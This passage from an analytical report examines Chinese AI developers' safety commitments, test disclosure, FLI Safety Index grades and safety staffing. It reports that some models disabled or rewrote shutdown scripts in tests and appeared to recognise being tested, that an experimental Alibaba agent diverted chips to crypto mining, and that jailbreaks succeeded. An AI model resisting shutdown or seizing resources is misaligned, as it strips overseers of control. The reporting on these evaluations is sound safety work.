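China's own version followed in December 2024, when 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry group guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax both signed, but an English translation of the list calls them "DeepQuest" and "Xiyu", so searching it for their familiar names will not find them.

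| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | not in 2024 | signed |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | not in 2024 | signed |
| Moonshot AI | not in 2024 | not among the first signers |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | signed, May 2024 | signed |
| MiniMax | apparently joined by February 2025 | signed |

The China AI Safety and Development Association sponsored an expanded version of the 2024 commitments, which came out at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Wang (2025) reports that the association's members launched the new text and that CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, led the work. According to the Chinese security news site Secrss, the new text adds promises to guard against frontier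 risks and to cooperate internationally.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts DeepSeek as absent from this second round. A commenter on the article objected that the round was only a plan for future work, which no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just described how they were carrying out the first set of promises. By both accounts, DeepSeek signed in 2024. If the commenter is right, its missing signature in 2025 doesn't mean it had backed away. It is unclear whether Alibaba or Moonshot joined the 2025 version.

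### Which promises would take resources

Keeping four of the six promises from December 2024 would take staff, money or chips. Signers agreed to name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialised teams, to have red-teaming experts test models before each release or update, to run regular penetration tests on their infrastructure, and to research frontier safety. The other two promises cover data security and transparency.

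These promises set no numerical requirements, such as a minimum team size or share of compute, and the text doesn't list required tests. A company that assigned two people to red-teaming for one week could say it had kept its promise, as could one that assigned fifty people for three months.

Even a developer short of chips could keep the promise to test every update without using much of its compute. DeepSeek released two versions of V4 Pro and two of V4.1-Flash between April and October 2026. If each of the four had received the basic round of 500 chip-weeks from the earlier worked budget, the total would have been 2,000 chip-weeks in about half a year. That is 0.4% of what a fleet of 20,000 chips provides in that time, or 1.5% of what 5,000 chips provide. However, each round of testing could also delay a release.

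A company could also keep the promise without running a single dangerous-capability evaluation. For large models, the text prioritizes general reasoning and also reliability in fields such as healthcare, education, finance and law. Singer points out that the Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines for severe risks, while the Chinese ones give more space to data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to appear to restrict an industry it hoped would boost the economy.

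### Whether anyone checks

The December 2024 text places signers under "the oversight of all stakeholders" but specifies no inspector or penalty. Singer considers it more than symbolic because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Proposals by the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signers might therefore prepare for the promises to become law.

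Secrss reports that CAICT planned to work with the signers to put the 2025 version into practice through disclosure and testing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models a year later, with data leaks and hallucinations among the risks it is meant to address. The authorities could use such a benchmark to check whether companies keep their promises, but there is no sign yet that they intend to. No source cited here reports a public finding by CAICT that a named company had kept or broken a promise.

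The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can look for a published safety framework. AI Frontiers says no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. Z.ai is the most notable case, because it signed first and the Future of Life Institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Writing a policy takes almost no compute, so a chip shortage is a poor excuse for not having one, though a company might hesitate to commit publicly to tests it would then have to run before every release.

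### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as a detailed safety guide that any developer could adopt. None of the five developers wrote it. It has no signatories, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have neither joined nor refused.

The framework sorts models into three zones for each risk. In the green zone, a developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should add safeguards and limit the release. In the red zone, it should stop developing or deploying the model. When the laboratory applied the framework to existing models in 2025, it put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most belonged there too.

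*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the laboratory for this work but does not count it as a frontier developer. A company that adopted the framework would avoid much of the writing, but it would still have to run the tests and accept a red result on a model it wanted to sell.

### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

The broadest evidence on disclosure is a SemiAnalysis count covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a Reuters report on the count. The nine companies are the five developers discussed here (with all of Alibaba in place of the Qwen team) plus ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun.

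| What the developer had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| some other safety disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| nothing on safety | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures in the second and third rows are calculated by subtraction. The 13 releases in the third row presumably had a disclosure that either contained no test result or that SemiAnalysis could not match to a single model.

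The first two rows are easy to confuse. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, says that 3.6% of the releases were "accompanied by" a published safety report, but that figure includes the 22 results that came later. Only 1.1% of the releases had a published result on launch day.

The count's main weakness is that it treats every size and every dated snapshot of a model as a separate release. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, counts as six releases because it comes in three sizes and two versions. A developer that tested only the largest and most capable model in such a family and published the result would score one out of six, even though a model too small to help make a bioweapon doesn't need its own bioweapons test. White puts the number of Qwen models at nearly 400 by April 2026. If SemiAnalysis counted all of them, Alibaba's habit of releasing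 many variants accounts for almost half of the total.

Counting only flagship models would make the companies look better. If 100 of the 857 releases were flagships and all 31 results concerned them, the share with a result would rise from 3.6% to 31%, but the share with a result by launch day would still be only 9%. Counting every release therefore exaggerates how little the companies publish, but it probably isn't the reason so few releases have a result at launch.

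The count also starts in 2021, when models could do much less harm, and ends just before several companies began to publish more. Thorbecke reports that Tencent released its Hy4 model with an 81-page system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and tests. The card was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested Hy4 before its release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

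The other steps in Thorbecke's column are less informative. Z.ai did security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 in stages, and Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship while keeping a more powerful version closed. SemiAnalysis would probably not count these descriptions of safety work unless the companies also published their test results. Still, Tencent published its system card in the same month that Washington tightened the rules on rented chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of chips keeps companies from publishing about safety.

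### DeepSeek's documents from V3 to V4

DeepSeek's record shows why accounts of a company's disclosure can conflict. The V3 technical report, published in December 2024, contained no test of how the model handled harmful requests. The first R1 paper, published in January 2025, said that DeepSeek had trained the model to be harmless, but gave no safety results. The only effect it reported was that the safety training made R1 refuse some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, on which it would otherwise have scored over 70%.

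In September 2025 Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper, with a supplement containing the safety results for R1 and V3 described earlier. DeepSeek had published no safety results for these models in the spring of 2025 but had done so by that winter, so accounts written at those two times can disagree and both be correct. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, both models would count as having results only after launch, about eight months after for R1 and nine for V3.

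DeepSeek didn't do this consistently. The V4 model card from DeepSeek (2026), dated three days after the model's release in April, covers the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. It has no results on refusals, jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, and the closest it comes to safety is describing how the company removes personal information from the data. Its headings closely follow the documentation form that the EU offers to makers of general-purpose models, so DeepSeek may have written it mainly for regulators.

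Repeating the Nature test on V4 Pro would have been cheap, because DeepSeek already had the 1,120 questions. Asking each one with and without a jailbreak, and with and without the risk control system, produces 4,480 answers. At 5,000 tokens per answer, that is about 22 million tokens. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations each:

2 × 49 billion × 22.4 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

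An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does that much arithmetic in about an hour and a half. Chips are usually much less efficient when they generate text, but at a tenth of that speed the job would still take only about 15 chip-hours. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why the model card reports no such test, whether DeepSeek ran one and left it out or never ran one.

A fuller account of V4 Pro, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), appeared in late November, seven months after the model's release. It covers the August version of the model. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a price they had agreed in advance, but could not review, change or block the findings. The assessment examines hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and whether the model could escape human control, which was the main focus of news reports.

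Concordia found V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model could help someone find and exploit a software flaw, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails around the model raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points.

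The customer who paid for the assessment is unlikely to have wanted some of these results, which makes it easier to trust. But Concordia had only ordinary API access, so it could not say what DeepSeek had tested internally. It also found the August version much safer than the April one, an improvement DeepSeek made in under four months while still short of chips.

In October, a month before Concordia's report, Fangcun AI published an assessment of a different model, the update to V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free compute or special access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), so the assessment is not part of DeepSeek's own disclosure. Fangcun AI is a small outside group, and it still ran 34 evaluations through the public API in three weeks, so DeepSeek could do the same.

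Fangcun found that after a warning that shutdown was coming, V4.1-Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Concordia found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The 39% and 40% figures are easy to mix up, but they come from different tests of different models. Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

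### What silence can and cannot show

A developer may run tests and keep the results private. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* relays an anonymous source's claim that DeepSeek runs dangerous-capability evaluations before each new release and doesn't mention them publicly. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art evaluations of this kind below one in five. Neither the claim nor the estimate comes with evidence that outsiders can check.

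Chinese developers certainly do some testing that they don't publish, because regulators require it before a public launch. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a required safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Companies also reportedly test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. SemiAnalysis would record "nothing on safety" for a model that had gone through all of this. But the requirements ChinaTalk describes cover matters such as political content, violence and discrimination, so they are not evidence that developers privately test for bioweapons or loss of control.

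SemiAnalysis's count is compatible with very different amounts of private testing, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of their safety results they publish. If they published half, the 31 published results would imply tests on 62 of the 857 releases. If they published a tenth, the figure would be 310, more than a third of all releases.

Publishing test results takes very little compute, however much the tests themselves require. Once a developer has a result, it needs people to write it up and managers who are willing to let customers, rivals and regulators read it. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why a developer doesn't publish the results of finished tests, though it could explain why some tests were never run.

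## Scorecards that grade the developers

Experts can grade a developer by combining its documents, its models' test results and its survey answers. The best-known such scorecard, the AI Safety Index, covers three of the five Chinese developers: Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three get low grades, but they lose many of their marks on things that need hardly any chips.

### How the institute makes the index

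The Future of Life Institute publishes the index about twice a year to put reputational pressure on AI companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part in them
- current harms (9): safety benchmark scores, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use
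- safety frameworks (4): whether the developer has published one, and how thorough it is
- existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control
- governance and accountability (4): company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10): openness about models, voluntary commitments and conduct in public policy

The staff relied mainly on public documents but also emailed each company 35 questions in April. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral as the four that didn't respond. It adds that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so the institute may not mind harsh grades.

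The grades come from seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each grades the domains closest to their expertise. The factors within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may give the most weight to test results and another to whistleblowing.

Each letter grade has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If three reviewers gave a company a C, a D and an F in one domain, its score there would be (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1, which is a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a D or gave widely different grades.

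### The results, and how they have moved

The table gives the Summer 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute, with the overall scores from the Winter 2025 edition for comparison.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
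| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
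| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Moonshot and MiniMax have no grades. The institute chose companies partly by their rank on a public leaderboard as of 11 April 2026, three months before Moonshot released Kimi K3. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time.

Small differences in the table mean little. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and two of them lowered Z.ai's grade there by a third of a letter, Z.ai would fall behind Alibaba.

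The Chinese companies' scores have also moved much more than those of Anthropic, the leader. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition gave DeepSeek 0.37 and Zhipu (Z.ai) 0.62. Their scores rose to 1.02 and 1.12 by December, then fell in July 2026. Anthropic stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 throughout. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half in the next seven, but its safety work is unlikely to have changed that much.

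Between the last two editions, the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, two reviewers left, and one joined. The models under review changed too, which may have lowered DeepSeek's marks. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the winter edition two months after Nature published DeepSeek's safety results for R1, but the summer reviewers looked at V4, whose model card has no such results. DeepSeek's grade for risk assessment fell from D to F.

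Reviewers may also change their minds about the same behaviour. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress. In Summer 2026, it criticised all three Chinese companies for deferring entirely to government guidance, which it said amounted to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. An emergency plan is narrower than a whole strategy, but Z.ai could have gone from praise to criticism without changing its attitude to the authorities.

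### The evidence behind the F in risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute published the evidence sheets that its reviewers used. For risk assessment, the institute's staff looked for tests of five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, scheming by the model, and manipulation. The sheets list "Not Mentioned" under all five for DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

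Z.ai's column is almost as empty. The company had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but the sheet has no details of them. The sheet lists a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in real software, but the staff noted that Z.ai had not presented this as a risk assessment. Z.ai said in its survey reply that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

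None of the nine companies got credit for experiments that measure how much a flagship model helps people do harmful tasks, or for independent review of their own safety tests, which are two of the six indicators. The Chinese companies fell behind the leaders on the other four, one of which is a reward scheme for people who report jailbreaks and similar faults. Running such a scheme takes money and staff but very few chips. The staff found no public scheme at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic's pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many kinds of request.

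The grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which combines two claims. An empty column supports the first only if the company ran no tests, and it is little evidence for or against the second. The institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies report. The F is therefore hardly better evidence about spending than the companies' own documents.

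DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro, but the assessment came out too late for this edition. It may not raise DeepSeek's score much in the next one, because the indicator for outside testing covers tests done before a model's public release.

### Why the marks for current harms are better

The current harms domain depends less on what a company publishes, because reviewers could see how its models did on public benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, including ones for jailbreaks and discrimination. AIR-Bench uses 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies to measure how often a model appropriately refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and fairness as well as safety. The Center for AI Safety's collection, on which a lower score is better, includes tests of lying under pressure and attacks on agents.

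| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |

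Alibaba had the highest HELM Safety score of any company tested, and Z.ai had the highest on AIR-Bench. The shortage of chips didn't stop these developers from training models that do well on standard safety questions.

Some of these averages are not directly comparable because they cover different tests. Gemini scored zero on HELM's discrimination test, and its 0.87 is the average of the other four tests. With the zero included, its average would be 0.70. A zero on a multiple-choice test probably means a technical fault, so leaving it out may be right. But DeepSeek's average includes its poor score of 0.49 on the same test. Without that score, DeepSeek would average 0.89 and be ahead of Gemini.

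The Center for AI Safety's average for Alibaba leaves out the test of attacks on agents, for which Alibaba has no result. DeepSeek scored 90.9 on that test and Z.ai 75.8, compared with 41.5 for OpenAI. Higher scores are worse, so including a result might have raised Alibaba's average. CAISI also found DeepSeek's older models vulnerable to attacks on agents. Z.ai's C- fits CAISI's description of the later GLM-5.2 as "mixed" on safeguards and security.

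The rest of the domain has little to do with chips. All three Chinese companies get credit on the sheets for watermarking because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated content, whereas the staff found no text watermarking at Anthropic. But DeepSeek had left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. During a training run, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME diverted some of the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly.

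### How much of the grade needs chips

Three of the six domains (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing) mostly concern policies, disclosure and public conduct. They contain 18 of the 37 indicators and, because all domains count equally, make up half of the overall score. A company could improve in all three without using a noticeable amount of compute.

Z.ai has a D-, an F and a D in these domains. If it raised all three to a C, it would gain at least 3 points in total. Dividing by six gives at least 0.5 on the overall score, which would take Z.ai from 0.88 to about 1.4 and put it ahead of Meta. To get there, it would have to do things like publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, both of which the institute recommends.

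The basic tests in risk assessment need some chips but not many, according to the cost estimates given earlier. A chip shortage could matter most for existential safety, since that domain covers safety research that may need large experiments. But no company scored above a D+ there, so the grades do little to distinguish companies with many chips from those with few.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, doesn't offer scarcity as the explanation either. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed a lack of regulation, which he said has let competition between companies override safety precautions. His opinion is about the whole industry, and it fits China less well because Chinese developers face binding rules on content and labelling.

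### Western norms and the briefing on Chinese rules

Some indicators arguably suit Western companies better. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators cover whether a company reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signed the Seoul commitments, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. China isn't in the G7, and a Chinese company may see little point in reporting to it. In its Summer 2025 report (copied on a Chinese site as *AI安全指数*), the institute itself added a caveat about its choice of norms after giving Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades.

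The Future of Life Institute's main answer is to brief reviewers on Chinese law. The briefing says that Chinese companies often follow draft rules and voluntary standards before anyone can enforce them, and suggests this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary promises. The sheets also summarise the Chinese rules relevant to each domain. The institute's Winter 2025 report concluded that rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

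The briefing is less helpful on risk assessment, where it says no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. A draft Shanghai standard lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the capabilities that may be dangerous, but it isn't in force. Reviewers therefore couldn't point to any legal duty on the companies to offset the blank columns. Where the law did help the companies, the institute gave them limited credit, saying their ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership.

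Western norms probably explain only a small part of the gap. If information sharing didn't count and each letter grade in the other five domains had its lowest possible value, the only change in the ranking would be that Alibaba moved ahead of Z.ai. Two Western developers, xAI and Mistral, failed.

### What one unanswered survey can cost

A company's grade can fall while its spending on safety stays the same, because one indicator is whether it answers the institute's survey. Suppose a company answers the survey one year and ignores it the next, but keeps the same safety staff, tests and safeguards. A reviewer who weights the ten information-sharing indicators equally might give it 4 points for answering and 0 for not answering. Its score in that domain would fall by 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and its overall score by 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 0.07.

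That is enough to matter near a boundary. xAI answered the survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and its 0.65 is just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. Under these assumptions, answering would have lifted it to 0.72 and a passing grade. (Most of xAI's fall since the winter must have other causes, such as its image generator producing sexualised pictures of children.)

A developer that doesn't answer the survey can also lose marks in other domains, because the staff use survey answers as evidence there. Z.ai gets credit for its plans for handling incidents, for example, while DeepSeek and Alibaba may have similar plans that reviewers never heard about. But answering can expose a weakness, as it did when Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests.

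### SaferAI and other ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates AI companies on their policies for identifying and reducing risks. In an earlier round, described in a TIME article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, no company scored better than "weak". The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety frameworks domain, though the index's own reviewers award the grades, so agreement between the two that a company's framework is poor isn't independent confirmation.

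Scorecards that rate published policies also have little to assess in China. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy, and none is Chinese. The list includes Cohere and Magic, start-ups far smaller than Alibaba, so a developer doesn't need a large company's resources to write a safety framework.

Chinese institutions have mostly graded models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and the Beijing Institute's ForesightSafety Bench measure what models can do and how they behave. They don't cover companies' governance or disclosure, so neither is a Chinese counterpart to the AI Safety Index. A Chinese index might give more weight to compliance with Chinese law and less to voluntary promises.

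The index and CAISI's tests both put DeepSeek behind Z.ai. The American comparisons agree less about Google, which is third in the index although one of its models did very badly in Gray Swan's cheating tests. The index gives each company one grade, based mostly on its flagship model, so it can miss differences between a developer's models.

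## Safety staff at Chinese developers

Most routine safety work needs few chips but a lot of skilled labour. Somebody has to invent attacks, write test questions, judge the answers and decide what to do about a bad result. A developer could have enough chips for this work but too few people to do it, and more chips would then help little.

### How many people the companies employ

Accounts differ on how many people work at DeepSeek. White put the number at around 300 in April 2026. *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Ifeng, cites a person close to the company who said in June that it had never had more than 200 people, over half of them working on algorithms. White may have counted interns or people at the parent fund.

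DeepSeek aims to have 1,000 people by the end of the year, three to five times as many as in the spring, according to an investor quoted in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026). The same article says that Moonshot has stayed at about 300, even after the success of Kimi K3.

| Company | Staff | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about 300 | April 2026 | White's visit |
| DeepSeek | never above 200 | June 2026 | person close to the company |
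| DeepSeek | 1,000 (target) | end of 2026 | an investor |
| Moonshot AI | about 300 | September 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Z.ai | 883 | 2025 | share prospectus |
| Z.ai | about 1,000 | 2026 | outside estimate |

These totals include both the people who build the models and the people who sell them. White found fewer than 10 people on DeepSeek's business team. Z.ai earned almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, which takes a lot of sales and support staff. It may therefore not have many more researchers than DeepSeek.

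Small companies can also spare fewer people for specialized work. A job that takes ten people regardless of the company's size would occupy 1% of Z.ai's staff but more than 3% of Moonshot's.

### What is known about their safety teams

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies to list their teams that work mainly on technical safety research and give the number of full-time technical staff on each. Z.ai was the only one of the five developers to give a number. It listed one team, its Safety Center, with "10+" staff.

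The form asked companies to separate immediate product safety from forward-looking research, such as studying how a model reaches its answers. Z.ai described the Safety Center's work as product safety, including jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an online safety controller. It said it has an internal plan for keeping human-level AI under control, which it hasn't published because the field is changing quickly. It didn't list a team that researches this problem.

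If "10+" means 10 to 19 people, the Safety Center has 1–2% of Z.ai's staff. Its share of the technical staff would be higher, and other engineers probably do some safety work, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai also told the institute that it has a round-the-clock duty roster for AI safety incidents. Keeping one person at a desk for all 168 hours of the week would take more than four people on 40-hour weeks, which is a large part of a team of ten or so. Z.ai probably shares this duty with its operations engineers or lets staff be on call from home.

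OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams in the survey but did not give headcounts, so the survey allows a comparison of scope but not of size. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including dangerous-capability evaluations, safety oversight and tests for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team and safeguards. Z.ai's description of its work did not include most of these areas.

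Alibaba, which didn't answer the survey, divides safety work between the Qwen team and a company security team. Counting only Qwen's safety researchers would miss some of the people who protect its services, but counting the whole security team would presumably include people who defend Alibaba's shops and cloud against ordinary hackers.

Less is known about DeepSeek and Moonshot. White found safety researchers at most of the labs but didn't say which labs had none. DeepSeek staff wrote the safety standards and test questions for the R1 paper, but they could have been a few people working part-time.

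According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek long put too little into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought this was a job for big companies, but it is now recruiting post-training staff. Developers do most safety training at this stage, so a shortage of staff could help explain why simple jailbreaks worked on V4 Pro.

### The job postings

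A company that wants more safety specialists will probably advertise for some of them. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines openings at the five developers and at ByteDance. Epoch AI, where all three work, had earlier done a similar study of Western labs.

In technical postings on their careers sites on 23 June 2026, American labs asked for a minimum of 5.5 years of experience on average, and Chinese labs asked for 1.6. Part of the gap arises because postings aimed at students and new graduates were counted as zero. Among postings that gave an explicit figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, which implies that roughly half of the Chinese postings in the comparison were counted as zero.

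The study doesn't give the share of job postings related to safety. Its table of work areas has rows for coding, role-play, robotics, science, cars, voice and other products, but none for safety. The companies may still have had safety openings, since the table covers only the areas the researchers chose to compare.

Even a count of safety postings would leave out people already in their jobs, people hired through a professor's recommendation and engineers who do safety work under another title. One posting can also cover many hires. DeepSeek had 47 postings in the June data, but in September the head of its Harness team, which builds software for AI agents, advertised about 150 openings in just two groups of jobs.

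*DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reports that all 150 jobs were in engineering and none in AI research. The 150 hires are about a fifth of the people DeepSeek would have to add to grow from 300 to 1,000. Some of these engineers may help with safety, because the team's head named the growing volume of evaluation tasks as one reason for hiring. A system that can run thousands of coding tests can also run thousands of jailbreak tests, although someone would have to write them.

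DeepSeek's June recruitment drive was broader, with 33 positions. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) mentions jobs for server engineers, training-data engineers and managers of specialised medical and legal data. TechNode adds that some positions were for building a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Neither article mentions a safety position, but neither lists all 33.

### Young researchers, students and interns

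White estimated that the AI researchers on the tour were about 25 years old on average, and one lab said it had high-school students on its team. Campus recruitment accounts for nearly 20% of the open engineering jobs in Wu and colleagues' data. DeepSeek opened all 33 of its June positions to interns, according to 凤凰网科技, and Xu reports that it promised to "let newcomers take on the most core and important tasks directly". But the September jobs asked for two to ten years of experience.

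The inexperience of a young workforce is a better explanation for missing biological evaluations than for missed simple jailbreaks. Judging whether a model's advice on growing a dangerous virus would work takes a trained biologist, but an intern could have tried the public jailbreak that worked on V4 Pro.

White says that most Chinese AI engineers learned specialised skills, such as building the software that serves models, at work rather than at university. Young engineers could learn red-teaming the same way, but they would need experienced colleagues to teach them, and interns who leave after a few months take what they have learned with them.

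The companies give skilled people time for jobs they think are important. A senior engineer at Z.ai told White that he gets a month before each launch to make sure the new model runs well on two popular open-source serving programs. If he has a nearly finished model for that month, safety testers could presumably test it then too.

### Content moderators and frontier specialists

A Chinese developer can employ many people on "safety" without having anyone who studies frontier risks, because the required checks of political content, violence and discrimination take a lot of labour. ChinaTalk reported that companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Generating the answers would take very little compute, but reading them all at one minute each would take one person 8 to 29 working weeks.

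People hired for these checks need to know Chinese law and politics, but they may not know how to test whether a model can break into a company network or would resist being shut down. A developer therefore can't simply reassign its moderators to run such tests. Some skills do carry over, because someone good at tricking a model into forbidden political statements could probably also get it to help with fraud.

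Frontier-safety work can also happen outside safety teams. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a member of the same tour as White, describes a developer who trained a company's agents and whose main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written an internal safety framework, partly based on work by the American non-profit METR. A count of staff with "safety" in their job titles would probably leave these people out.

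### Where the specialists are

Much of China's visible work on frontier risks comes from outside the five developers, from groups such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Fangcun AI. Beijing has several institutes, some of which share people. According to the Future of Life Institute, Yi Zeng directs a city laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment" and is also a professor at Renmin University, as well as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Counting institutions would therefore overstate the number of specialists, and the sources cited here include no direct count.

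Companies do draw on this group. For example, DeepSeek paid Concordia to assess V4 Pro. Hiring outsiders provides expertise quickly, but an employee could have tested unfinished versions of the model and asked for changes.

Universities are the most likely source of new specialists. White reports that more of China's best students now study in China, and that many who trained at American universities are coming back. But universities such as Tsinghua have too little computing power for deep experimental research and depend on partnerships, so a student who wants to study the safety of large models may have to join a company or a government-backed laboratory first. Companies can also recruit abroad. MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco in June, though Wu and colleagues don't say that any were in safety.

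### How staff and chips limit each other

Suppose a developer has a ten-person safety team and 20,000 chips. Six of the ten keep the classifiers and other live protections working. The other four have 104 working weeks between them in a 26-week release cycle. Managers give the team 1% of the cycle's compute, or 5,200 chip-weeks.

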